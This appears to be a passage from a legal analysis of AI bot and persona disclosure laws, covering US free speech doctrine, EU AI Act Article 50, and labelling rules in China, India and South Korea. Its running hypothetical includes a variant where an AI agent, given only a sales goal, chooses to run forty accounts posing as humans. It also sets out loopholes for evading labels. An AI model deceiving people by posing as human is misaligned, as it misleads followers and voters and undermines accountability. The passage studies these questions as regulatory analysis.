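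If Character Technologies is right, a state could not ban the forty accounts outright, because their followers could object. But a right to receive speech does little to justify concealing who or what produced it. A label leaves every post available and tells readers something many would want to know. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that classed certain foreign films as "political propaganda" and required disclosures about them, partly because the public could still see the films and had more information for judging them. Readers' rights would count against a label mainly where the audience enjoys not knowing whether an account is a bot, or where the label gets the account deleted.

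The company in variant B would still have a free speech claim, because the law would require it to write a label. The claim would be weaker than an artist's, since the label would not interrupt anything the company had chosen to say. An agent's independence therefore weakens the case against mandatory disclosure more than it weakens the case against a ban.

### A rule limited to sales

A duty to disclose bots that sell things is the easiest of the three designs to defend. The disclosure is a short factual statement in a commercial setting, so *Zauderer* probably applies. Lamo and Calo compare it to the federal requirement that paid influencers disclose their sponsors, and suggest that legislatures start with commercial bots. The commercial half of California's law is even easier to defend because it covers only deception, and the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

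Recent disputes over business disclosures suggest some caution. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and that xAI has appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A bot label is far simpler than any of these disclosures if it is true, but it might not be true of an account where an employee rewrites half the posts.

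A law requiring bots to disclose themselves in sales is harder to defend if it also covers the friendly posts that come before a sales pitch. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a transaction, so a court would probably give full First Amendment protection to a friendly post such as a recipe for lentil soup.

### A rule limited to elections

A disclosure rule limited to elections has a stronger purpose but is harder to defend in court, because political speech gets the most protection and a rule that applies only to it invites strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, even while striking down AB 2839. In October 2026, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit kept an injunction against a law on compulsory workplace meetings because the law covered only political and religious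 messages. As the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's Captive Audience Ban on Ice* explains, officials could tell whether an employer had broken the law only by examining what the employer had said. They would likewise have to examine what a bot had said to tell whether it was trying to influence a vote.

California's best argument is that courts have long accepted disclosure requirements in campaigns. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) upheld disclaimers on political advertisements because they were substantially related to an important government interest, a milder test than strict scrutiny. *I Smell a Bot* argues that a bot label reveals less than those disclaimers because it does not identify who is behind the account. Mendez thought that strict scrutiny would apply even if the deepfake disclaimers resembled campaign finance disclosures. That view is hard to reconcile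 with *Citizens United*, although that case concerned organised campaign advertising, not posts by individuals.

The political half of California's bot law would do better under strict scrutiny than AB 2839, the state's deepfake law, did. AB 2839 punished material that harmed a candidate but not material that helped one, and it let almost anyone who received the material sue. The bot law does neither. Judge Mendez also thought fact-checking and user-written notes could replace a ban on deepfakes, but they work less well against hidden bots. Readers can check whether a politician said something, but only the platform can see the signs that an account is automated, such as its login addresses and typing rhythm.

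A bigger problem is the poor fit between the rule and the harm. Lamo and Calo observe that much of the damage comes from the number of bots, when thousands of accounts make a topic trend or swamp a discussion, and labelled bots can do that too. *I Smell a Bot* still predicts that California's law would survive, but suggests dropping its political provisions and extending its commercial ones to bots that seek clicks for advertising money.

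A free speech challenge to California's law, which requires an intent to deceive, has about even odds of success. New Jersey's law has no such requirement and is more vulnerable. A narrower law could cover only organised campaigns, as California's Assembly Bill 2355 does for committees' AI-made advertisements, or only the weeks before a vote. Arizona requires disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates only in the 90 days before an election and exempts satire. A law with either limit would not cover a company that comments on a ballot measure on its own initiative months before the vote.

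### A rule for every bot

A disclosure duty on all bots has the legal advantage that officials need not examine what a bot says. Courts judge a content-neutral rule about the manner of speech by intermediate scrutiny, which requires a significant government interest, a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest, and other adequate ways to communicate. EFF argued in May 2018 that an all-bot rule would fail even that test, because protecting buyers and voters does not justify labels on art, and an artist whose work depends on uncertainty would have no other way to create it. After *X Corp.*, the rule might face strict scrutiny anyway, since it compels noncommercial speech.

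Careful drafting can remove some of these difficulties. The Knight Institute essay raises concerns about scheduled posts, holiday auto-replies and the speech-to-text tools that disabled people use. A definition limited to accounts whose posts are composed by software would exclude all of these. The failed AB 410 was narrower still, covering only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Exempting art, satire and research is riskier, because officials would then have to judge content, and the rule could no longer be defended as content-neutral.

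A state could argue that people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, whatever the subject. That argument is stronger now than in 2018, when few bots could sustain a friendship. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices would not let the government punish a lie merely because it was false. A state would probably have to prove that undisclosed personas harm people even when they aren't selling anything or discussing an election.

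An all-bot disclosure rule is therefore the least likely of the three to survive a free speech challenge, though it is the only one that clearly covers the forty accounts during the eleven months when they posted about running and cooking.

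## Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required most AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are artificial, whatever they talk about. A similar rule in the United States would be the kind of bot disclosure law least likely to survive in court. Article 50 also requires professional users of AI to label deepfakes and some published texts. Neither duty depends on an intent to deceive, which is the hardest element to prove under California's 2019 law.

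The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed account of how to apply the article. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their primary reference. The Commission seems to go further than the Act's wording on several points that matter for personas.

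| Part of Article 50 | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Put machine-readable marks in the output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
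| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered the image, audio or video | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4), text | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote or altered text informing the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The remaining duty, in Article 50(3), covers systems that recognize emotions or categorize people by biometric data, and seldom affects online personas. The December date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The amendment gave existing systems four more months to add machine-readable marks but did not delay any other duty in Article 50. From August, an existing chatbot that also makes pictures therefore had to tell users it was an AI, even if its pictures carried no marks until December.

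### Which accounts count as interactive

In paragraph 30 of its guidelines, the European Commission breaks the scope of Article 50(1) into four elements:

- The account runs on an AI system. Simple rule-based replies, such as out-of-office emails, don't count.
- The system's purpose includes interaction, so that it and a person can respond to each other.
- The interaction is direct. The system sends its own messages, typically in real time or close to it.
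- The other party is a human being. Exchanges between machines don't count if they are not for people to read.

The Commission lists AI bots on social networks as an example, and the forty accounts meet all four elements. They do so even if an account starts the conversation, because content that prompts a human response can also be interaction. If the accounts talked to one another in public, as the fox8 accounts did, Article 50 would probably still cover them, since the exchange is meant for followers to see. Article 50 would not cover a bot that answers keywords with stock phrases, although California's law could.

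Followers who read posts but never reply may have no right to a notice under Article 50(1). The Commission describes the people this provision protects as those directly interacting with the system, and mentions people who merely see its output only in connection with marks and labels. This limit matters less in practice because a provider can hardly disclose to the people who reply in a public thread without also disclosing to everyone else who reads it.

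Providers can choose the form of the notice. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough. It rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, metadata that people can't see, vague words such as "assistant", and anything that people would easily overlook in normal use. For an account that people see in a feed, a label beside its name on every post would probably be enough, but the word "AI" at the end of a long biography probably would not.

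A persistent persona may need to disclose more than once that it is an AI. The Commission expects periodic reminders where people could become emotionally attached to a system, where a long exchange touches on distress, or where the system deals with children or elderly people. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that the person is confused. If a woman who had followed one of the example accounts for six months wrote to it about her divorce, a notice she saw in the first week would not be enough.

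The Act exempts a provider if the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Commission limits this to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. It isn't enough that people know bots are common online. A human profile picture counts against the provider, and an account with a human name and face on a public social network clearly doesn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't apply if the audience includes children or other vulnerable people who would be less likely to realize they are interacting with an AI. Coding assistants sold only to professional developers qualify, as do computer-controlled characters in some single-player games.

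Article 50(1) has no exception for art. An account that ran on AI and answered people would have to disclose that it was AI, even if its audience enjoyed not knowing whether a human was behind it.

### Naming the person behind an agent

According to paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines, developers must design AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf" they act. For undisclosed personas, the second duty could matter more than the first. Followers of the forty accounts would learn that the friendly runner works for a shoe company. In the MJ Rathbun case, where the operator stayed anonymous, Scott Shambaugh would have known whom to complain to or sue.

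The Act's text gives this duty little support. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. When the Commission restates the duty elsewhere in the guidelines, it mentions the artificial, non-human nature of the other party but not anyone behind it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page summarising the guidelines, also omits the second duty. Even paragraph 31 later omits the principal, when it says that a provider who can't predict whether an agent will meet people must instruct it to disclose "itself as such" wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

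The Commission bases its argument on the purpose of the disclosure duty. It says that people need to know where an agent comes from, who delegated authority to it and who is accountable for what it does. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory statements that precede its articles, says the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions and decide how far to trust a system. Knowing that a shoe company runs an account helps with both.

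A court can use a law's purpose to choose between two meanings of a phrase, but no phrase in Article 50(1) seems capable of meaning that an agent must say who it works for. A legislature might also not want such a rule, for example because someone who sends an agent to ask a clinic about treatment may not want to give their name. The Commission stresses that the duty to add machine-readable marks concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for that purpose. A fine imposed only because an agent failed to name its principal would probably be overturned on appeal.

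Some providers may follow paragraph 31 anyway, because building in the disclosure is easier than arguing about it. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity through the EU's digital identity wallets. For companies, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also fills part of the gap. It forbids traders to pose as consumers, so the shoe company would probably break it when its invented runners recommended the product, whatever Article 50 requires.

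### Synthetic faces

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The forty runners and cooks do not exist, so a company might think their portraits fall outside the definition.

The European Commission disagrees, holding that it is enough that the subject could plausibly exist. It expressly includes realistic AI-generated personas and excludes only content that could not mislead anyone, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. The test is objective, so the company's reasons for choosing the faces are irrelevant. On this reading, the company must label all forty portraits from the first day, when the accounts are still discussing food.

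This interpretation makes the word "existing" nearly redundant, since any realistic picture shows something that could exist. A court might reasonably hold that a face belonging to nobody does not resemble an existing person. But the Commission's argument is stronger here than its argument about principals, because the text can support its reading. A generated portrait resembles existing persons in the sense that it looks like real people, and it can deceive people just as well as a copy of a real face. The Court of Justice could decide either way.

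Even if the Commission is right, the duty to label deepfakes has limits. A label on a portrait discloses only that the face is artificial. Many people use AI-made portraits, so a follower could still assume that a human writes the posts. An operator who uses a stolen photograph of a real woman has no deepfake to label, although the woman could complain under other laws. The Commission also says that nobody has to label deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026. An operator who generated a persona's face in January 2026 could apparently leave it unlabelled for years, which would favour the accounts that have had the longest to gain followers.

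The Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, which lets their makers disclose the deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The company could not use this rule by calling its personas fictional characters, because the Commission requires the fiction to be evident to the audience. For example, the Commission says that a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product does not qualify.

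### Text on matters of public interest

A deployer must also label AI-written text, but only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, so most public social media posts count. Text can inform the public by conveying opinions as well as facts, but short texts that communicate little of either do not count. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety.

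A comment that explains why a ballot measure would raise rents needs a label, though "Vote no!" may be too short to need one. Soup recipes and ordinary advertising don't need labels, but the Commission treats advertisements differently if they make claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. The accurate post about the shoes' weight and price wouldn't need a label, but the claim that they cured a runner's sore knees might. Some of the earlier posts could also need labels. A long post on training with a damaged knee is similar to one of the Commission's examples, a lifestyle article comparing how diets affect a disease.

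The label is unnecessary if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's standard for this review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. Having an employee skim the agent's posts every morning would not meet this standard, though it might have been enough to avoid California's failed AB 410.

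Editorial responsibility is a problem for anyone who runs an anonymous persona. The persona can't hold it, because it is neither a person nor an organisation. The company can, but the European Commission says that the responsible party's identity and contact details should be public and easy to find. Putting the company's name on the forty profiles would defeat most of their purpose. Naming the company only in the legal notice on its own website should not be enough, since a reader who sees a comment from an invented local parent has no reason to look there.

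Again, the Act requires less than the guidelines. Someone must hold editorial responsibility, but the public need not know who. A company with a careful but secret reviewer could argue that it meets both conditions and may leave the ballot comments unlabelled under a false name. The Commission says that disclosing who is responsible ensures accountability and follows existing media standards. This is fairly persuasive, because responsibility that no reader can trace does little to justify dropping the label. But the same rule would also affect a blogger who earns a living by writing about corruption under a pseudonym and uses AI to draft articles. That blogger would have to label every article or give up anonymity, even if a human had checked every fact.

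### Ways around the duties

The largest gap in Article 50(1) is that it binds only providers. A company that buys an agent and instructs it to stop introducing itself as an AI is a deployer, so Article 50(1) does not require it to keep the introduction. The company would still have to label deepfakes and public-interest text, but not the agent's everyday conversation.

Responsibility might then fall on the agent's provider. The European Commission says providers must keep people informed throughout a system's life, whoever uses it, but only for the system as they supplied it. If a customer can turn off the disclosure with one sentence in a prompt, an authority could argue that the provider designed it badly. The argument would be much weaker if the customer had to break into the software.

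The company could also become a provider itself if it modifies someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The Commission gives retraining on new data as an example, but does not say whether new instructions would count. A company that hides behind forty invented names could also argue that it put nothing into service under its own name. A court would have good reason to reject an argument that rewards concealment, but would have to read the definition broadly to do so.

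Jones Walker objects more generally that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to apply a label. That is true, and Article 50 will do little to stop determined fraudsters. But it lets authorities act against an undisclosed persona without proving fraud, and it may restrain ordinary companies that would rather not break a clear rule.

An operator can also avoid Article 50(1) by having a human post the system's output. If a worker asks a chatbot for a post and pastes the answer into an account, the worker is communicating with readers, not the system. The European Commission tries to prevent abuse by saying that the possibility of human review does not remove the duty. Humans must properly review the messages, send them, and be the main participants in the conversation. An office like the Internet Research Agency's could meet that standard with fewer staff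 than it once needed, since reading a post takes less time than writing it. Its workers could post AI-written remarks about cakes and favourite music under false names without disclosure. Their political posts would need a label unless they met the conditions for editorial responsibility.

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a spoken conversation in which researchers test whether people can tell an AI system from a human, a test that disclosure would ruin. Researchers might want to extend the exclusion to experiments like the University of Zurich's, which used undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit. Ethical standards and data protection law still apply to research under the exclusion. A company could not easily claim it for its forty accounts, because they are also meant to increase sales and so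 are not solely for research. Nor could the company use the separate exclusion for testing a product before its release if it ran the tests under real-world conditions.

Police and other public authorities can also run undisclosed personas if a law authorises it. The Commission mentions undercover AI agents that communicate with suspects. The law must specify when and why the authorities may use the personas, and protect the rights of other people.

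### Machine-readable marks and the code of practice

Article 50(2) can help where an operator won't disclose anything. The provider of a generative system must mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated, whatever the customer plans to do with them. If the marks survive, a social network could detect that the same kind of system wrote every post from forty accounts posing as unrelated runners. However, the marks don't count as disclosure to people, so a deployer can't use them in place of a visible label.

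In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with Article 50(2) and 50(4), and it later judged the code adequate. Under the code, as Faegre Drinker summarises it, providers should use several layers of marking, and deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Supervisors will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce fines for those that do. Other companies must show that their own methods work, and should expect more requests for information.

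The code does not cover Article 50(1), so providers of chatbots and agents must use the guidelines to work out for themselves how to tell people they are interacting with an AI. Marking a picture is a technical problem, and companies can agree on a standard for it. Unfortunately, the duty most relevant to personas has the least detailed instructions.

The Commission also can no longer impose binding common rules if a code proves inadequate. The July text of its guidelines still refers to that power, but the EU removed it in the amending regulation published four days later, on the grounds that such rules were not strictly necessary.

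### Enforcement

Market surveillance authorities appointed by the member states enforce Article 50 against most companies. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company or corporate group makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

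One set of accounts could therefore involve two authorities. If the shoe company used an agent from a firm that also makes the underlying model, the AI Office would examine whether the firm had designed the agent to disclose that it is an AI. A national authority would examine whether the company had labelled its deepfakes and ballot comments. This would not change because the accounts appear on a very large platform, since the agent is not part of that platform. *You Talkin to Me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that national authorities may also interpret Article 50 differently.

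Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including a follower who has lost nothing. This is an advantage over California law, under which such a follower could not sue. But a complaint is a request for an authority to act and does not itself bring compensation.

The authorities also have better means than a private plaintiff of finding out who is behind an account. Under the EU's amending regulation, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and require it to keep data. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses. Its power to impose penalties expires after five years, but for a continuing violation the period begins only when the violation stops, so an operator could not escape by keeping a persona going for a long time.

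The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000, and a group with a turnover of €1 billion up to €30 million. Authorities consider whether the violation was negligent or deliberate when they set the amount.

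Authorities appear to have taken no public action under Article 50 in the first four months, though that is too short a period to conclude much from. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when it asked model developers about safety and security. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the summaries of training data they had failed to publish. The European Commission acknowledges that enforcement will depend on whether member states properly appoint their authorities and give them enough resources.

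### The duties of very large platforms

A social network that only carries other people's AI content is neither a provider nor a deployer of the system that made it, so Article 50 does not require it to find or label undisclosed bots. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks on AI content and help users detect it. If a platform offers a labelling tool that meets the requirements, deployers may use it, but the deployers remain responsible for the label.

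Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate. Their assessments must consider inauthentic use and automated exploitation of the service, terms that fit a network of hidden bots fairly well. A platform that fails in these duties risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

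The law suggests, among other measures, that platforms prominently mark images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. This covers fakes made by hand as well as by AI, so it is broader than Article 50(4). But platforms can choose which of the suggested measures to use, and this one does not cover text. A platform could decide that removing fake accounts, or showing their posts to fewer people, reduces the risk more.

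The duties concern risks across a whole service. Forty accounts that discuss running and one ballot measure would hardly be a systemic risk on a network with hundreds of millions of users, so a platform could miss them without breaking the law. If thousands of companies ran such accounts, the platform would have to respond to the pattern, but it would not have to give any individual follower an explanation.

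The Commission enforces these duties on very large platforms and, through the AI Office, enforces the AI Act for systems built into them. For those systems, the European Union treats the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act as the starting point. Officials need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission has already used other digital laws to address generative AI and opened a formal investigation in January 2026.

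### Variants A, B and C

The company in the forty-account example need not be based in the EU. Article 50 also applies to a deployer elsewhere who foresees that people in the EU will see the output, and the European Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as enough to meet that condition. An American company with accounts on a worldwide network would struggle to claim that it expected no readers in the EU.

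In variant A, where the company ordered the human personas, its duties depend mostly on whether it built or bought the agent. If its own engineers built the agent for its use, the company is probably both provider and deployer. It must then disclose that the accounts are AI from each account's first reply to a stranger, and label the faces and the ballot comments. If it bought a finished agent and told it to pose as human, it owes only the labels, and the supplier is mostly responsible for the eleven months of chat about running and cooking. The company therefore has the heavier duty if it built the agent, although followers see the same accounts in both cases. Its order to use human personas is not needed to prove a violation, but would probably increase the fine.

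The result is almost the same in Variant B, in which the company set only a sales goal. The company might argue that it is not a deployer because the agent decided how to run the accounts. The Commission defines a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, but adds that technical control is unnecessary. A company that gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the means has decided how to use it. If nobody at the company knew about the personas, the fine could be lower, but there would still be a violation.

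The company would have a better defence if it had hired a marketing agency and left every decision about AI to the agency. The Commission says that a business that commissions an advertisement in this way is not a deployer. The agency would then be responsible for the labels.

The gap is wider in Variant C. A person who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity has none of a deployer's duties, and the European Commission gives the example of people who share deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. The hobbyist could therefore leave the forty faces and the ballot comments unlabelled, even if thousands of voters read the comments. The exemption no longer applies if the hobbyist regularly earns money from the accounts, for instance through commissions on the shoes. The shoe company has no duties in this variant because it has no authority over the agent.

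The personal exemption does not cover providers, so the maker of a finished agent must still design it to disclose that it is an AI, even if they release it under a free licence. But many hobbyists assemble their agents from parts, such as an openly released model and free software like OpenClaw. Article 50 does not apply to models as such, or to people who publish components that are not complete AI systems. The hobbyist may then be the first person to have a complete system, and could count as its provider, because the Act's definition includes individuals who develop a system and put it into service under their own name.

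An authority could argue on that basis that the hobbyist had to build in a disclosure from the start. The hobbyist's inattention would be no defence, because the duty arises when a system goes into use, not when something goes wrong. The guidelines do not cover this case, and a court might hesitate to impose a manufacturer's duties on somebody who installed two free programs and wrote a paragraph of instructions. If the court did not impose them, nobody would have a duty under Article 50 to tell the followers anything.

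## Labelling laws in China, India and South Korea

China and India require social networks to do more to detect AI-made material than Article 50 of the EU AI Act does. In both countries, platforms must ask users to declare AI-made material, check for signs of it and label it. South Korea instead relies on the companies that supply AI services. All three countries mainly require content labels, not disclosure that an account is artificial.

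| | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Labelling measures | Amended intermediary rules | AI Basic Act |
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Who has labelling duties | AI services, platforms and users | Platforms and users | AI services |
| Must an operator label plain text? | Yes | No | No |

### China's visible and hidden labels

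China's measures apply to AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A visible label is one users can clearly perceive, such as a notice beside a post. A hidden label is stored in the metadata in a file's header and records the name or code of the AI service and a reference number for the content.

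In China, AI services must add a hidden label to everything they generate, but a visible one only where the output might confuse the public, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). The visible label can be very small. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, describes an "AI" corner mark for text, modelled on the "TM" beside a trademark. Yu's article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

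A user can ask an AI service for output without the visible label. The service must then explain that the user is responsible for labelling, and keep logs for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform's own duty depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform must tell readers that the content is AI-generated.
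- If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content, the platform must tell readers that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI.

Sources disagree about how hard platforms must look for these traces. OCPL describes active detection as a duty, while Yu writes that the rules do not make detection mandatory, partly to limit costs. The wording of the measures better supports Yu's reading. Platforms must check metadata, but the duty to mark suspected content begins only once a platform has detected something, and the measures set no minimum success rate.

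This matters most for text. Text pasted into a post has no file header, so the hidden label is lost. The platform then has to trust the user or guess from the style. OCPL reports that many people on Weibo and Rednote, two large social networks, complain of AI labels on posts they wrote themselves using popular templates. Pictures are easier to check, but commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on wholly AI-made images scored only 55 percent when AI had altered part of a real one. Taking a screenshot also removes the metadata. Reporters from Xinhua, the state news agency, found label-removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan, about $1.40 (*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks*, 2026).

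### Real names and multiple accounts

China also limits how many accounts one operator can hold, which Article 50 and the American bot disclosure laws do not. Freedom House notes that people must verify their identity before posting on social media. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided Through Official Accounts of Internet Users* (2021) add rules for accounts that publish to the public. A platform must check the registrant's phone number, identity card number or, for an organisation, its social credit code, and must refuse anyone who uses another person's identity. It must also set a "reasonable upper limit" on accounts per user and make further checks on anyone who wants more than one.

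The provisions forbid names, pictures and biographies inconsistent with the registrant's real identity. Chinese users commonly post under nicknames, so in practice this can't mean that accounts must display legal names. The text is mainly about accounts that pose as official bodies, companies or celebrities. Read literally, though, it would prevent a shoe company from registering an account as a woman who bakes bread.

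If the company in the forty-account example registered all its accounts on a Chinese network under its own name, the platform would know they had one owner and could refuse most of them. The company might instead ask forty employees to each open an account and hand it to the agent. The provisions require the platform's approval for such transfers, but an identity check at registration would not reveal them.

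Identity checks have not kept automated accounts out. Rednote dealt with more than 800,000 AI-managed accounts between January and April 2026, according to OCPL. Li (2026) reports in *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* that in March the platform announced a ban on accounts that AI tools register and run, and on those whose public posts all come from such tools. Li mentions no exception for accounts that label their posts.

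The 2021 provisions also forbid operators from using multiple accounts to publish batches of similar, low-quality content and create false public opinion. That wording fits bots that repeat a script better than it fits forty personas that each write differently.

The labelling measures would apply to the forty accounts from the first day, even when they post a lentil soup recipe. The duty to declare AI content does not depend on intent, and only the ban on removing labels mentions malice. An agent has no identity card, so the company that registered the accounts would probably be responsible in variants A and B, whether or not it chose the personas. The hobbyist in variant C would be responsible too, because the measures, unlike the EU's rules, do not exempt personal use. Mainland China does not hold votes on ballot measures, but a comment on a city's road plan would need the same label.

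Even so, followers who saw a label on the knee injury story could assume that a real runner had used a chatbot to tell it.

### China's rules on human-like services

A newer Chinese regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, does require disclosure. It took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026) and covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 18 requires providers to take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a real person (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Fines for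 serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to twice that if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

The measures probably don't apply to the forty accounts, for the same reason as the American companion chatbot laws. The measures are designed for a service that people have signed up for, with a user agreement, parental controls and an easy way to exit.

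A draft regulation on "digital humans" might come closer. China Daily reports that it would require service providers, users and platforms to label these characters for as long as they are on display. The draft seems aimed at avatars that imitate a person's looks, voice and movements, and may not cover a text account with a still portrait. The CAC closed its consultation on 6 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) and does not appear to have issued a final version. Yu has also promised labelling guidance for AI agents.

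### Enforcement in China

The CAC publishes large enforcement figures, but few of them clearly concern personas. Four months after the labelling measures took effect, Yu counted more than 150 billion labelled items from the main AI services and 220 million that platforms had marked. In April 2026 the regulator warned and penalised those responsible at three ByteDance services for inadequate labelling but gave no details, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

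Action against individual accounts mostly concerns false or harmful content. ECNS's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) reports penalties for more than 98,000 accounts that had published information without citing sources. The violations included missing AI labels, for example on videos of dogs cooking. By September, a campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The published cases included accounts that imitated public figures with AI-made faces and voices. They also included sites that hosted AI agents, but the violations there were sexual or otherwise harmful content, not agents posing as human.

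These totals combine missing labels with other offences, so they don't show how often officials punish people for hiding that an account is run by AI. Rednote's 800,000 accounts are better evidence of action against AI personas, but Rednote was enforcing its own policy to protect its community. In early June, OCPL's researcher still found many unlabelled videos on Rednote and WeChat that were obviously AI-generated.

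### India's declaration and verification duties

India's rules cover pictures and sound but not plain text. They define synthetically generated information as audio, visual or audio-visual information that a computer has created or altered so that it falsely appears real, according to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026). The law firm says the final rules clarified a previously ambiguous definition, so the omission of text is probably deliberate. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work do not count, LexisNexis (2026) reports.

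Under the rules, synthetic material also counts as "information" in determining whether a post is unlawful (Bar and Bench, 2026). This makes an AI-made video subject to the same takedown orders as any other post, but does not extend the labelling duty to text.

In India, users of large social networks must declare whether the material they upload is synthetic. The network must verify the declaration and ensure that synthetic material is prominently labelled, as summarised in Vision IAS's *Government notified the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2026). This is stricter than China's approach on one point, because an Indian platform must check the user's declaration even if it has noticed nothing suspicious. A platform that neglects its duties can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which may be a stronger deterrent than a modest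 fine.

The duty would cover little more than the faces on the forty accounts. Each portrait looks like a photograph of a real person, so the company or the hobbyist should declare it, and the network should detect it if they don't. The recipes, sales posts and comments on the ballot measure would need no label in variants A, B or C. The operator could avoid the duty by using a real photograph of running shoes as each profile picture.

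### South Korea's notice duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the least of operators. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 31 requires companies that provide generative AI services to tell users in advance that a service uses AI and to label its output. The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. But the Act distinguishes service providers from users, who receive an AI product or service, and places no duties on users.

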